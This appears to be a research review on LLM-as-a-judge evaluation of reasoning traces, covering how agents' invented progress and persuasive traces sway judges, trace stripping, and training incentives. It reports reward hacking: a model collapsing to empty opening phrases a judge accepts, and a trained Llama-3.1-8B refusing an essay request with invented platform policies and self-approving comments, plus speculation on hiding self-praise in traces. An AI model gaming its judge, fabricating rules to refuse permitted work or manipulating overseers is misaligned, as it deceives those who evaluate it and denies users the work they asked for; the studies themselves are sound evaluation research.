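*Gaming the Judge* tested three kinds of remedy. The simplest was to warn the judge in its prompt that the agent's reasoning might be misleading and tell it to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. The table shows how many percentage points invented progress added to the false acceptance rates of four judges.

| Judge | False acceptance rate, original reasoning | Increase without warning | Increase with warning |
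|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |

The warning removed more than half of the effect for the two stronger judges, a third for GPT-4o and very little for Pixtral. Telling a judge to rely on a screenshot helps little if the judge can't read it well.

The second remedy was a rubric. The judge first listed the key points the agent had to achieve, then marked the run against them. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

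The third was more computation. The researchers had GPT-4o judge each run many times and took a majority vote. Going from 4 votes to 32 cut the relative increase from invented progress from 93% to 84%. If GPT-4o's starting rate stayed at 29%, the increase fell from about 27 percentage points to 25. With the confident tone, it would have fallen from about 7 points to 4. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but it can't help much if the judge believes the same false claim nearly every time. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 think longer helped more. Its relative increase from invented progress fell from about 36% to 22% as its thinking budget grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

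Making judges harder to fool also made them miss real successes. The strong warning, or removing the reasoning, cut the share of reversed verdicts by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms, but the share of real successes that judges recognized fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly make a judge stricter rather than better at telling real progress from fake. Someone who warns GPT-4o should therefore have reason to think that failing agents invent progress, because the warning makes it miss real successes even if failing agents invent nothing.

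Screenshots leave out some of what an agent achieves, which may explain part of this loss. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons why judges miss real successes on phones. The agent may change a setting or delete an item without any visible sign on the screen, or the judge may rely on the last screenshot and overlook earlier steps. An honest account from the agent can fill in such gaps.

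Reasoning can also show a judge where a run went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 to find the faulty step in runs of a text-game agent. The models found it in 56% to 59% of runs with the reasoning, and removing the reasoning lowered that rate by 42 to 46 points. The size of the drop is partly an artifact, because the errors in these runs were often in the reasoning itself, and a judge can't see those errors once the reasoning is removed. In one example, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed before it has found the book.

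### Judges that can look for themselves

Newer judges can open files, query databases or browse the web, so they don't have to rely on what someone chose to show them. The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) inspects the agent's workspace and must link each judgment to evidence. The judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) can't see the agent's reasoning, and its prompt reads "Judge from what happened, not from any account of it."

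A judge with access to the record may still not trust it. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), eleven judge models struggled to spot subtle failures in long computer tasks, and giving them tools didn't consistently help. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect the results of each run, then added a false note saying an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 reversed 38% of its correct verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 11%.

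In most of the bad reversals the researchers classified, the Claude judge had done the checks and reached the right conclusion before giving in. One judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database, as the task required. It then failed the run and wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment".

An agent's own reasoning has less authority than an expert's note, so these figures probably overstate how far it would sway such a judge. Brown and colleagues also varied the note's position in a test where Sonnet 4.6 had to mark the kinds of error in a failed run. With the note in the judge's instructions, Sonnet marked 77% of the error types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 43% when the note was inside the run, as if the agent had written it. Repeating the note 25 times made no difference.

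A one-line warning against trusting earlier verdicts cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% of its correct verdicts to 5%. It also cut the helpful reversals, where the note led Sonnet to correct a mistake, from 30% of its wrong verdicts to 12%. Across all four judges, only about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation, so many of those the warning prevented may have been luck.

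### When there is no record to check

In question answering, the judge often has no record comparable to a screenshot. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that rely on the material they receive from judges that can look for missing evidence. A warning to rely on the record wouldn't help the first kind with the Green Day question, because the judge has no record.

Invented claims probably persuade judges in question answering too, since they persuaded judges of web agents even when those judges could see contrary evidence. But the 20 to 30 point effect can't be applied to question answering, because it measures the difference between two versions of a trace, and most of the question-answering experiments compared a trace with no trace. A careful style had only a weak effect on judges that could check the page in screenshots, but it may have a stronger effect in question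 answering, where a judge may have little else to go on.

Some judges of web agents see only part of the record. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge that checks runs for a training pipeline gets the agent's reasoning at every step, but only the first and last screenshots and a text version of the final page. If the agent claims midway through a run that a filter worked, the judge may have no screenshot from that step.

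When a model answers questions by searching the web, a judge can check its claims against the sources, if it can reach them. Brown and colleagues describe a run in which an agent claimed that the director Ari Aster had included *Fanny and Alexander* in a published list of favorite films. The site blocked the judge, Sonnet 4.6, from opening the list. In one attempt, the judge accepted the claim because the film was well known. In another, after a note saying that the run was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film.

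## Should the reasoning be stripped or shortened before judging?

Stripping the reasoning is the safer default when a judge only has to mark final answers, because reading the reasoning has mostly made judges more lenient without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is the wrong choice when the judge has to mark the reasoning itself. Shortening the reasoning is a common compromise, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces the judge's mistakes.

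An evaluator can show the judge any of the following along with the final answer.

| What the judge reads besides the answer | What this keeps | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any explanation in the answer itself | Every step, doubt and alternative in the trace |
| A summary | The main line of argument | False starts and the model's own wording |
| The first part of the trace | The starting assumptions and the plan | Late checks and changes of mind |
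| The last part of the trace | The final checks and the step to the answer | The assumptions behind them |
| Both ends, with the middle cut | The assumptions and the conclusion | Most of the working |
| The full trace | Everything | Nothing, but it may be 20 times as long as the answer |

Two traces from Tu and colleagues show why it matters which part of the reasoning is kept. The wrong album appears at the start of the Green Day trace, and the correct year, 1957, appears near the end of the Toyota trace. A judge that read only the first half of each would see the wrong album but would probably miss 1957.

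Summaries are harder to assess because a second model decides what to keep. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes a system that shortens traces for training smaller models, and it counts a short version as faithful even if it omits the false starts. Omitting them makes sense for training, but a false start may be a judge's best clue that the model was guessing. A summary may also read better than the original, and short, tidy explanations were enough to make judges more lenient in Cai and colleagues' study.

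### What evaluators do now

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how DeepSeek's R1 model scored on benchmarks including AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares pairs of replies to open-ended requests. DeepSeek showed the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, only R1's final summary and not its reasoning trace, to reduce the bias toward longer text. R1 still scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that doesn't reason first. Because the judge never saw a trace, R1's lead must come from its answers.

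The AlpacaEval scores also include a correction for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used a regression to estimate and remove the effect of length on the judge's choices. This method leaves the text uncut but, like Chatbot Arena's style control, can't correct for a trace that persuades the judge by its content.

NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator, a program for running benchmarks, can strip reasoning traces automatically. *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* explains that most benchmarks expect only the final answer. In its sample results, stripping cuts the average response from 192 words to 39. For a related set of NVIDIA services, the settings in *nemo_microservices.types.shared.reasoning_params* also let the user name the tag that ends the reasoning and choose what happens to unfinished reasoning.

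Researchers who want the judge to read the reasoning often shorten it to fit. *Compress-Distill* removes the middle of any original trace longer than 40,000 characters, so the judge sees both ends. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) does the same for traces longer than 60,000 characters and adds a note telling the judge about the cut. The note seems worth copying, since a judge might otherwise mistake the gap for a missing step in the reasoning.

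The same study also limits what the judge decides. On multiple-choice questions, the judge reports which option the response chose, whether or not it is correct, and a program compares that letter with the right one. A persuasive trace has much less influence on this task than on judging correctness. The judge also gives its own verdict on correctness, but the researchers don't use it.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning and removed the final answer "to avoid bias" before judging. They wanted to know whether typos and other small changes to a question make a model's reasoning worse, so they had GPT-5 rate Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning from 0 to 100 for coherence, completeness, clarity and how well it justified the answer.

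That precaution probably achieved little, because the prompt included the correct answer and a trace's conclusion is usually obvious from the reasoning. Reasoning that led to correct answers scored higher, which Romanou and colleagues take as a sign that the ratings are meaningful. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-5 marked down any reasoning that led toward the wrong option. The separate ratings also had correlations of at least 0.9, so GPT-5 may have made one overall judgment and repeated it.

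### How a trace gets past the filter

According to NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_evaluator.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor* (2025), the program finds the closing reasoning tag and deletes everything before it. If a model reaches its token limit before writing that tag, the program passes on the whole unfinished trace by default. Reasoning is therefore most likely to reach the judge when traces are longest. Users can change this setting so that the judge receives an empty answer instead.

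Treating a response that runs out of tokens before its final answer as empty is arguably right, since a user would have received no answer either. But it can hide a partial success. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines models that had parts removed to save computing and that often reason until they run out of tokens. Its judge checks whether the unfinished trace ever states the correct answer as its own result, and ignores the value if it appears only in a rejected idea or an intermediate calculation. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model had worked out, but a leaderboard shouldn't count an answer found this way unless every competitor gets the same allowance.

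The filter has other weak points. If it hits an error, it logs it and passes the response on unchanged. If the final answer mentions the closing tag, as an answer about parsing model output might, the filter also deletes everything in the answer before that mention.

Some reasoning isn't tagged, so a filter that looks for tags will miss it. In NVIDIA's sample results, 812 of the 3,672 responses contained no tagged reasoning, and at least one response of 863 words, the longest in the set, went through uncut. The figures don't show whether it contained any reasoning. Markers also vary between models. According to NVIDIA, Mistral's Magistral uses square brackets, and IBM's Granite 3 models start their reasoning with "Here's my thought process:". When a judge compares two models, a filter set up for one model's tags may remove nothing from the other's response.

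Even if a filter removes the whole reasoning trace, the explanation in the final answer remains and may repeat the full derivation. If one model's answer is a bare number and the other's includes a page of working, the judge still sees reasoning from only one side. An evaluator who cares only about correctness can extract the number from both answers. For open-ended requests, the explanation is part of what the user wanted, so it makes no sense to remove it.

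Showing the judge whatever reasoning is available is no fairer, because developers release different amounts of it. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), which uses models' thinking to make AI raters more reliable, tests explanations written after the answer as a substitute for thinking that developers withhold. An evaluator could ask both models for explanations of the same length, but the judge would then compare how well they defend their answers.

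### What a small leak is worth

Suppose two equally good models compete, and 10% of one model's traces leak to the judge. If that model's win rate on those comparisons rises from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate becomes

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%

A shift in win rate from 50% to 52% is worth about 14 Elo points. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 4,900 comparisons, so an evaluator probably wouldn't notice it in the results. Counting the unfinished reasoning traces is much easier, and NVIDIA's program does this automatically.

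If a trace leaks because the model ran out of room, the question was probably hard and the response has no final answer, so the model might lose most of those comparisons. Real leaks therefore wouldn't be a random tenth of the responses. If the model's win rate on that tenth fell to 20%, its overall win rate would be 47%, and its rating would drop by about 21 points.

The size of that penalty would depend on the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, compared five judges' scores for 35 replies that broke off early with their scores for 365 complete ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the incomplete replies scored 0.68 lower for following instructions when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged them, but only 0.17 lower when Granite-4.2-30B did. All 35 incomplete replies came from Qwen3-8B, so some of the gap may reflect other faults of that model.

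### Verdicts on shortened text

Evaluators sometimes shorten a judge's input by accident. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models on Indian financial regulation, the judge's software had been cutting answers at 500 characters and reference answers at 300. The researchers removed the limits and judged the 449 affected answers again. The judge changed its verdict on 52 of them (12%), accepting 19 it had rejected and rejecting 33 it had accepted.

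*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a similar check on 120 runs by AI agents. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had been given trimmed transcripts with a prompt that described them as complete. With the full text, it changed five verdicts from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. In both studies, some verdicts might have changed on a second reading of the same text, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of the cuts.

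Neither study shortened the reasoning trace while leaving the final answer intact. No published experiment seems to have done so by cutting a fixed share of every trace, such as half, and then measuring the judge's verdicts.

Many experiments cut traces by a fixed share, but they test whether a model can still reach the answer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the first part of each trace by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH500 and told the model to answer immediately. Given the first 75% of the trace, the model still solved more than 90% of the problems it had originally solved. It solved about 75% of them given the first 50%, and nearly 50% given the first 25%. Cutting the trace also turned some wrong answers into correct ones.

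*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) comes a little closer to testing a judge, because a different model, GPT-4o mini, reads the partial trace. But GPT-4o mini is prompted to solve the problem itself, so it never has to accept or reject someone else's answer. A half-finished trace may contain enough to solve a problem and still make a wrong answer look convincing.

A fairly simple experiment is still missing, in which a judge would mark equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, each shown with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trace. If the false acceptance rate jumped with the first quarter and then stayed level, the presence of any reasoning would be enough to sway the judge, and shortening traces would be pointless. If the rate rose steadily, shortening them would help. If it fell once the trace included the mistake, the judge would be using the trace as evidence.

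The experiment should also test cutting the reasoning trace from the start and from the end. When Tu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, those at the start usually lowered the pass rate more than those at the end, so the opening of a trace may have more influence than its length suggests.

*Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) describes a technique that could reduce the compute needed to judge a reasoning trace cut at different lengths. To speed up text generation, a judge marks a draft at many cut points in a single pass, and the system keeps the draft up to the last point marked correct. A mask keeps later text from affecting each verdict. An experimenter could apply the same method to a trace by placing the final answer after each cut.

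### The case for leaving the trace in

Some judges catch mistakes only when they can read the trace, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with many of Qwen3-8B's answers. Tu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should show judges more than the answer. But Claude also rejected far more correct answers when it could read the trace, so the advice suits a developer who uses a strong judge to filter many attempts better than it suits a leaderboard.

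Stripping the reasoning also prevents a judge from checking the steps, which could be easier than solving the problem again. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard math problems, step by step. Their verdicts agreed with human experts more often than their steps were correct. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts exactly as often as its steps were correct, so these models must have caught some real errors.

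By contrast, a result from *HSRM* (2026) favors leaving the reasoning out. The paper trains a scorer on a model's internal activity instead of its text. On MATH500, the scorer ranked attempts at the same problem better using only the activity from the final answer than using the whole trace. The researchers suggest that during the trace, the model may be considering a wrong idea that it later drops. But the model had its whole trace available when it wrote the answer, so the activity at that point can still carry information from the trace. Deleting the trace from a judge's prompt therefore removes much more information than ignoring the trace's activity does.

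Some tasks require judging the reasoning itself. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) tests models on predicting the outcome of Korean court cases. A model can predict the right outcome even if it overlooked half of the dispute, so the AI judge also checks whether the trace covers the issues in the court's judgment and gets them right. Safety can also require judging the trace. When DeepSeek trained R1, its reward for helpfulness used only the final summary, but its reward for harmlessness also covered the trace, because the trace could contain harmful material.

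The trace can also show how an answer went wrong. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. On two multiple-choice sets, when Qwen3-32B first switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, its trace still supported the correct answer about half the time. In one case, the user asked "Are you sure?" and the trace concluded that the answer was C, but the model replied D.

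A judge that saw only this reply would correctly mark it wrong but couldn't tell that the reasoning was right. A judge that saw both the reply and the reasoning might give the model credit for C, even though the user received D. The answer and the reasoning therefore need separate marks. Li and colleagues also tried rewriting the answer to match the trace, but this lowered accuracy on both sets because the trace often also contained the wrong option from the user's challenge. An evaluator who fills in a missing answer from the trace could pick up the wrong option in the same way.

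### Changing the judge instead

A developer may get more from improving the judge than from editing what it reads. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, from September 2025, is the best comparison of ways to improve a judge. It tested three small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The average includes a fourth set, not shown, of ordinary chat, on which every version scored between 92% and 96%.

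| How the judge works | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 60% | 84% | 77% | 79% | 1.0 |
| Sees seven marked examples | 69% | 92% | 79% | 84% | 8.2 |
| Gets a rubric | 69% | 95% | 79% | 84% | 1.3 |
| Gets a reference answer | 70% | 90% | 86% | 85% | 1.4 |
| Reasons first | 79% | 88% | 96% | 90% | 1.8 |

Reasoning first helped most overall, and it used less than twice as much compute as answering immediately. The rubric was better for safety, where the right verdict depends on specific rules. A judge can also be too small to benefit. Even when it reasoned first, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing.

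A judge needs enough tokens to reason. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) gave models that check videos only the first part of their own saved reasoning, then had them answer. In the most successful of four sets of runs, the success rate was 18% with no reasoning, 19% with the first 64 tokens, 78% with 256 and 99% with 1,024. In the least successful set, it never passed 29%. A developer who limits a judge to a sentence or two of reasoning may get little benefit from it.

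None of these experiments shows whether a judge that reasons first can resist a misleading trace. The RewardBench judges compared ordinary replies, and Tu and colleagues' judges didn't reason first. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' debates, where thinking made readers somewhat harder to mislead.

A reliable reference answer makes most of this unnecessary, because the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches the reference, and the trace doesn't help with that. In the RewardBench experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, so some may have been wrong. They still raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on reasoning by 9 points, but they lowered the smallest judge's accuracy on ordinary chat from 64% to 57%.

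If there is no reference answer, the judge can solve the problem before reading the trace. The trace then can't influence the answer the judge reaches, but it may still lead the judge to abandon that answer, as persuasive explanations sometimes did in Cai and colleagues' study. Solving first also fails when the judge makes the same mistake as the answering model, and it helps little with problems the judge can check but can't solve.

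Another option is to use the trace only to reject answers. The judge grades the answer alone, then grades it again with the trace, and the answer passes only if the judge accepts it both times. In a rough test of this rule based on results from Tu and colleagues, with Qwen3-8B as the judge on Natural Questions, 41% of the wrong answers passed both times, compared with 50% when the judge saw the answer alone.

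The rule would raise the false rejection rate from 16% to at most 20%. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, accuracy would be between 69% and 72%, compared with 67% for the answer alone. Part of this small gain may come from asking twice, since any judge becomes stricter if an answer has to pass two tests. The rule would not help Claude, which was already too strict when it saw the trace.

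### Which choice suits which task

For questions with a known answer, the best choice is to strip the trace, extract the final answer and compare it with the reference. A program can do this when the answer is a letter or a number. If the wording varies, a language model can do the comparison, as long as no hidden length limit cuts off either text.

For open-ended requests, the evaluator should show the judge what the user would see, usually the final answer with its explanation. The evaluator should treat both models the same way and publish the number of unfinished reasoning traces for each. A judge that reasons before deciding is worth the extra compute here, especially when the two answers are close in quality.

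The full trace may help a judge filter many attempts at a hard problem, but only if the judge is strong enough to check it. The strength of the answering model also matters, since traces from DeepSeek-V3.1 misled even the strong judges. A developer can test a particular pair of judge and answering model by having the judge grade 100 correct and 100 wrong answers with and without the traces. That sample is large enough to reveal changes as large as those on Natural Questions.

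For legal analysis, safety reviews and studies of why models fail, the judge needs the full trace and a list of what to look for. It should grade the answer before seeing the trace, so that the quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the answer's grade. If the trace is too long to fit, it is sensible to keep the beginning and end and tell the judge that the middle was cut, though this advice is based on common practice, not on measured improvement in the verdicts.

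## What does a model learn when its judge can read its reasoning?

A model in training learns to write whatever its judge rewards, so if the judge can read the reasoning, the model may learn to write more persuasive traces, more cautious ones or almost none. The results on marking suggest that a weak judge would reward persuasion, but nobody seems to have tested this by training a model against one. The closest training experiment used a judge that checks facts one by one, which creates a different incentive.

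### How a verdict changes the model

Developers usually turn verdicts into training through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a program adjusts it so that the better-scoring ones become more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 with a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model first writes several responses to the same question, 16 in R1's case. Each response gets a reward, for example 1 if a judge accepts it and 0 if not. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

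advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, it makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts 4 of the 16 responses, each accepted one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the judge accepts all 16, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

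The formula applies the same advantage to every word of a response, including the trace, without identifying which words led to the reward. If accepted responses contain "let me make sure" more often than rejected ones, the model will write it more often, whether or not the phrase helped.

Training shapes the trace even when the judge never sees it. Luck aside, a phrase in a hidden trace can earn reward only by leading to an answer that the judge prefers, whereas a phrase in a visible trace can also earn reward by swaying the judge directly.

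### What a correct answer is worth

Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers on Natural Questions. The acceptance rates they measured give a rough idea of how strong each incentive would be.

| | Trace hidden | Trace shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer accepted | 84% | 96% |
| Wrong answer accepted | 50% | 86% |
| Gain from being correct (before rounding) | 35 points | 10 points |

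A correct answer is 35 percentage points more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one when the trace is hidden, but only 10 points more likely when it is shown. Adding a trace to a wrong answer raises its chance of earning the reward by 36 points. If training made the model correct on an extra tenth of the questions, its average reward would rise by 3.5 points with traces hidden and by one point with traces shown.

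This calculation uses evaluation results, and Tu and colleagues didn't train a model on these verdicts. The 36 points are also the difference between a full trace and no trace, but a reasoning model normally writes a trace every time. In a group of 16 responses, the judge would therefore compare traces with each other, and the study doesn't measure how much a persuasive trace gains over a dull one.

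GRPO would also reduce the contrast a little, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. Rewards vary less when the judge accepts 88% of answers than when it accepts 58%, so each difference counts for more. If every question had these average rates, showing the judge the traces would cut the advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one from 0.70 to 0.31, a factor of a little over two, compared with three and a half for the raw rates. But the judge would also accept all 16 answers in about one group in eight, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

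A different judge would create a different incentive. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, being correct was worth about 62 points when the trace was hidden and 48 when it was shown. Because traces made this judge stricter, a model that could choose how much reasoning to show would learn to show as little as possible. When GPT-4o judged answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, showing the traces reduced the value of being correct from about 77 points to about 10. Even a strong judge like GPT-4o, if it could read the traces, would therefore give DeepSeek-V3.1 little incentive to become more accurate.

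### Training with the trace hidden

*Thinking LLMs* (October 2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes Thought Preference Optimization, an early method for training a model's reasoning without letting the judge read it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that normally answers straight away, and prompted it to write down its thoughts before its response.

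In each round of training, the model received 5,000 instructions and wrote eight outputs for each. A program cut off the thoughts, and a judge scored the responses alone. The researchers then paired the output with the best response and the one with the worst, and put the thoughts back into both:

preferred = thoughts + highest-scoring response

rejected = thoughts + lowest-scoring response

Training on these pairs made the preferred outputs more likely, so thoughts that came before good responses became more common even though the judge had never seen them. The researchers hid the thoughts from the judge because no available judge could assess them, and because users get only the response, so it made sense to reward that directly.

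Having to write thoughts initially lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, it reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained the same way without thoughts. On Arena-Hard, the two trained models scored 37.3% and 33.0%, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training itself and about four points from the thinking, which only began to help in the second or third round.

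The judge's taste for long text showed up in the part it could see. Without a correction, the responses of the model that didn't write thoughts grew by about 15% in a single round. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected score = N(score) − ρ × N(length)

Here N rescales a value relative to the other outputs for the same instruction, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable ρ, the responses mostly stopped getting longer.

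After four rounds, the thoughts were 61% shorter when the prompt left their form open and 30% shorter when it asked for a draft and a critique. This fits the idea that extra reasoning brings no reward by itself when the judge can't see it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't train a matching model whose thoughts the judge could see.

Hiding the trace also doesn't help if the judge rewards the wrong thing in the response. On grade-school math, the original model solved 69.7% of problems when told to give only the number. The version trained without thoughts solved 51.3%, and the versions trained with thoughts solved fewer still. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved math, and the researchers suggest adding more and using a judge that can tell whether a math answer is right.

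DeepSeek also kept the trace out of R1's helpfulness reward to avoid interfering with the reasoning. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winning and losing responses were about equally long overall, which left 66,000 pairs.

Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better. Hiding the trace removes only one way to exploit a judge, since a model can still do so in many ways through its final answer.

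### Grading the trace claim by claim

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with and without a visible trace. They trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to make fewer false statements in long answers. Their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, split each text into single claims and checked them against reference documents. The main part of the reward was 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise.

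The judge checked the entire trace in one version of the training, only the final answer in another, and the model's own summary of its reasoning in a third. Checking the entire trace improved results on Facts Grounding, a test of answers based on a supplied document, but worsened them on LongFact, where the model has to rely on its own knowledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge mistook tentative ideas for final claims, including errors that the model later corrected.

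An all-or-nothing reward makes this problem severe for long traces. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a text with 10 claims passes 60% of the time, but one with 50 claims passes only 8%. The model therefore does best by writing little and leaving out any idea it isn't sure of, even though much of the purpose of a trace is to try out uncertain ideas.

The final answers show the pressure to make fewer claims. When the judge checked only the answers, the average number of claims in MiMo-7B's answers on Facts Grounding fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, so saying less was partly an improvement. A holistic judge like Qwen3-8B seems likely to encourage longer traces, since it accepts more when there is more to read.

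Wang and colleagues chose the summaries as the best balance, but their figures don't clearly favor summaries over checking only the answer. Checking only the answer gave the higher share of fully correct answers in four of six comparisons, which covered two models and three tests of long answers. On short trivia questions, Qwen3-4B got more right after training with summaries (45.4% against 41.2%) but also gave more wrong answers (28.9% against 18.8%), because it declined fewer questions.

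### Paying for the first line

A judge can also reward a response that merely announces reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, only had to check whether each response matched a reference answer. The model in training stopped solving problems and wrote just a short phrase that would normally introduce a solution. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them.

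The researchers then gave a range of judges ten nearly empty responses to questions from five datasets. Some responses were opening phrases in various languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a mistake.

| Judge | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate for any response and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 81% | 95% |
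| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |

These models are old now, but the result is a warning about reference answers, which should make judging easy. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on grade-school math from 88% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. When it could see the question, the judge may have solved the math problem itself and compared its own solution with the reference, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

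Having the judge reason first didn't reliably help either. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%.

Training the judge on examples of the trick worked. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 marked responses, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to the original set. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It agreed with human markers about as well as a judge trained without the fragments.

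The fragments account for only part of the improvement. The judge trained on just the original 160,000 examples had an average rate of 1.1%, down from 13% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the fragments mainly fixed the remaining bad cases, where the rate had been as high as 11.5%. The fragments also cover only the openings of traces. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases from later in a trace, such as those signaling checking or backtracking, might also fool judges, but they leave that for others to test.

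The collapsed run complicates the worry that judges will reward longer reasoning, because this judge accepted a very short sign of reasoning that the model had found. Such a collapse is at least easy to notice, since the responses are obviously useless, but a model that learned to add a check that verifies nothing to each trace would be much harder to catch.

### Text written for the judge

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can still teach a model to manipulate it. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using open-ended requests whose answers no program can check. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate them. Then they trained other small models against these judges and had GPT-OSS-120B score those models' answers. The judges reasoned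 before scoring, but the models trained against them answered directly.

When the judges didn't reason, most of the models eventually earned the top score from them, but the models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose at first and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the decline. When the judges reasoned, both scores kept rising, which looked like real progress.

When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama-3.1-8B generated a refusal that cited a platform policy against such writing. It then generated a marker that the response was finished, a comment approving of the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B kept scoring these answers highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

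The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small model scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Another version, trained with a pairwise judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

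Testing the judges on ordinary answers beforehand would not have predicted how training would go. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 89.3 out of 100 for agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that had a rubric but didn't reason scored 89.7. But GPT-OSS-120B rated models trained against the first judge highly and models trained against the second poorly. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-120B gave lower ratings to models trained against judges with shorter reasoning. However, these ratings were not a reliable measure of quality, since the highest-rated model refused to do its job.

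These models had no reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would write in one. But the text that swayed the judges was in the answer, where any user would see that something was wrong. If a judge also read the trace, a model could put its self-praise there and leave the answer looking normal. Users of the leading closed models would then have no way to see the self-praise.

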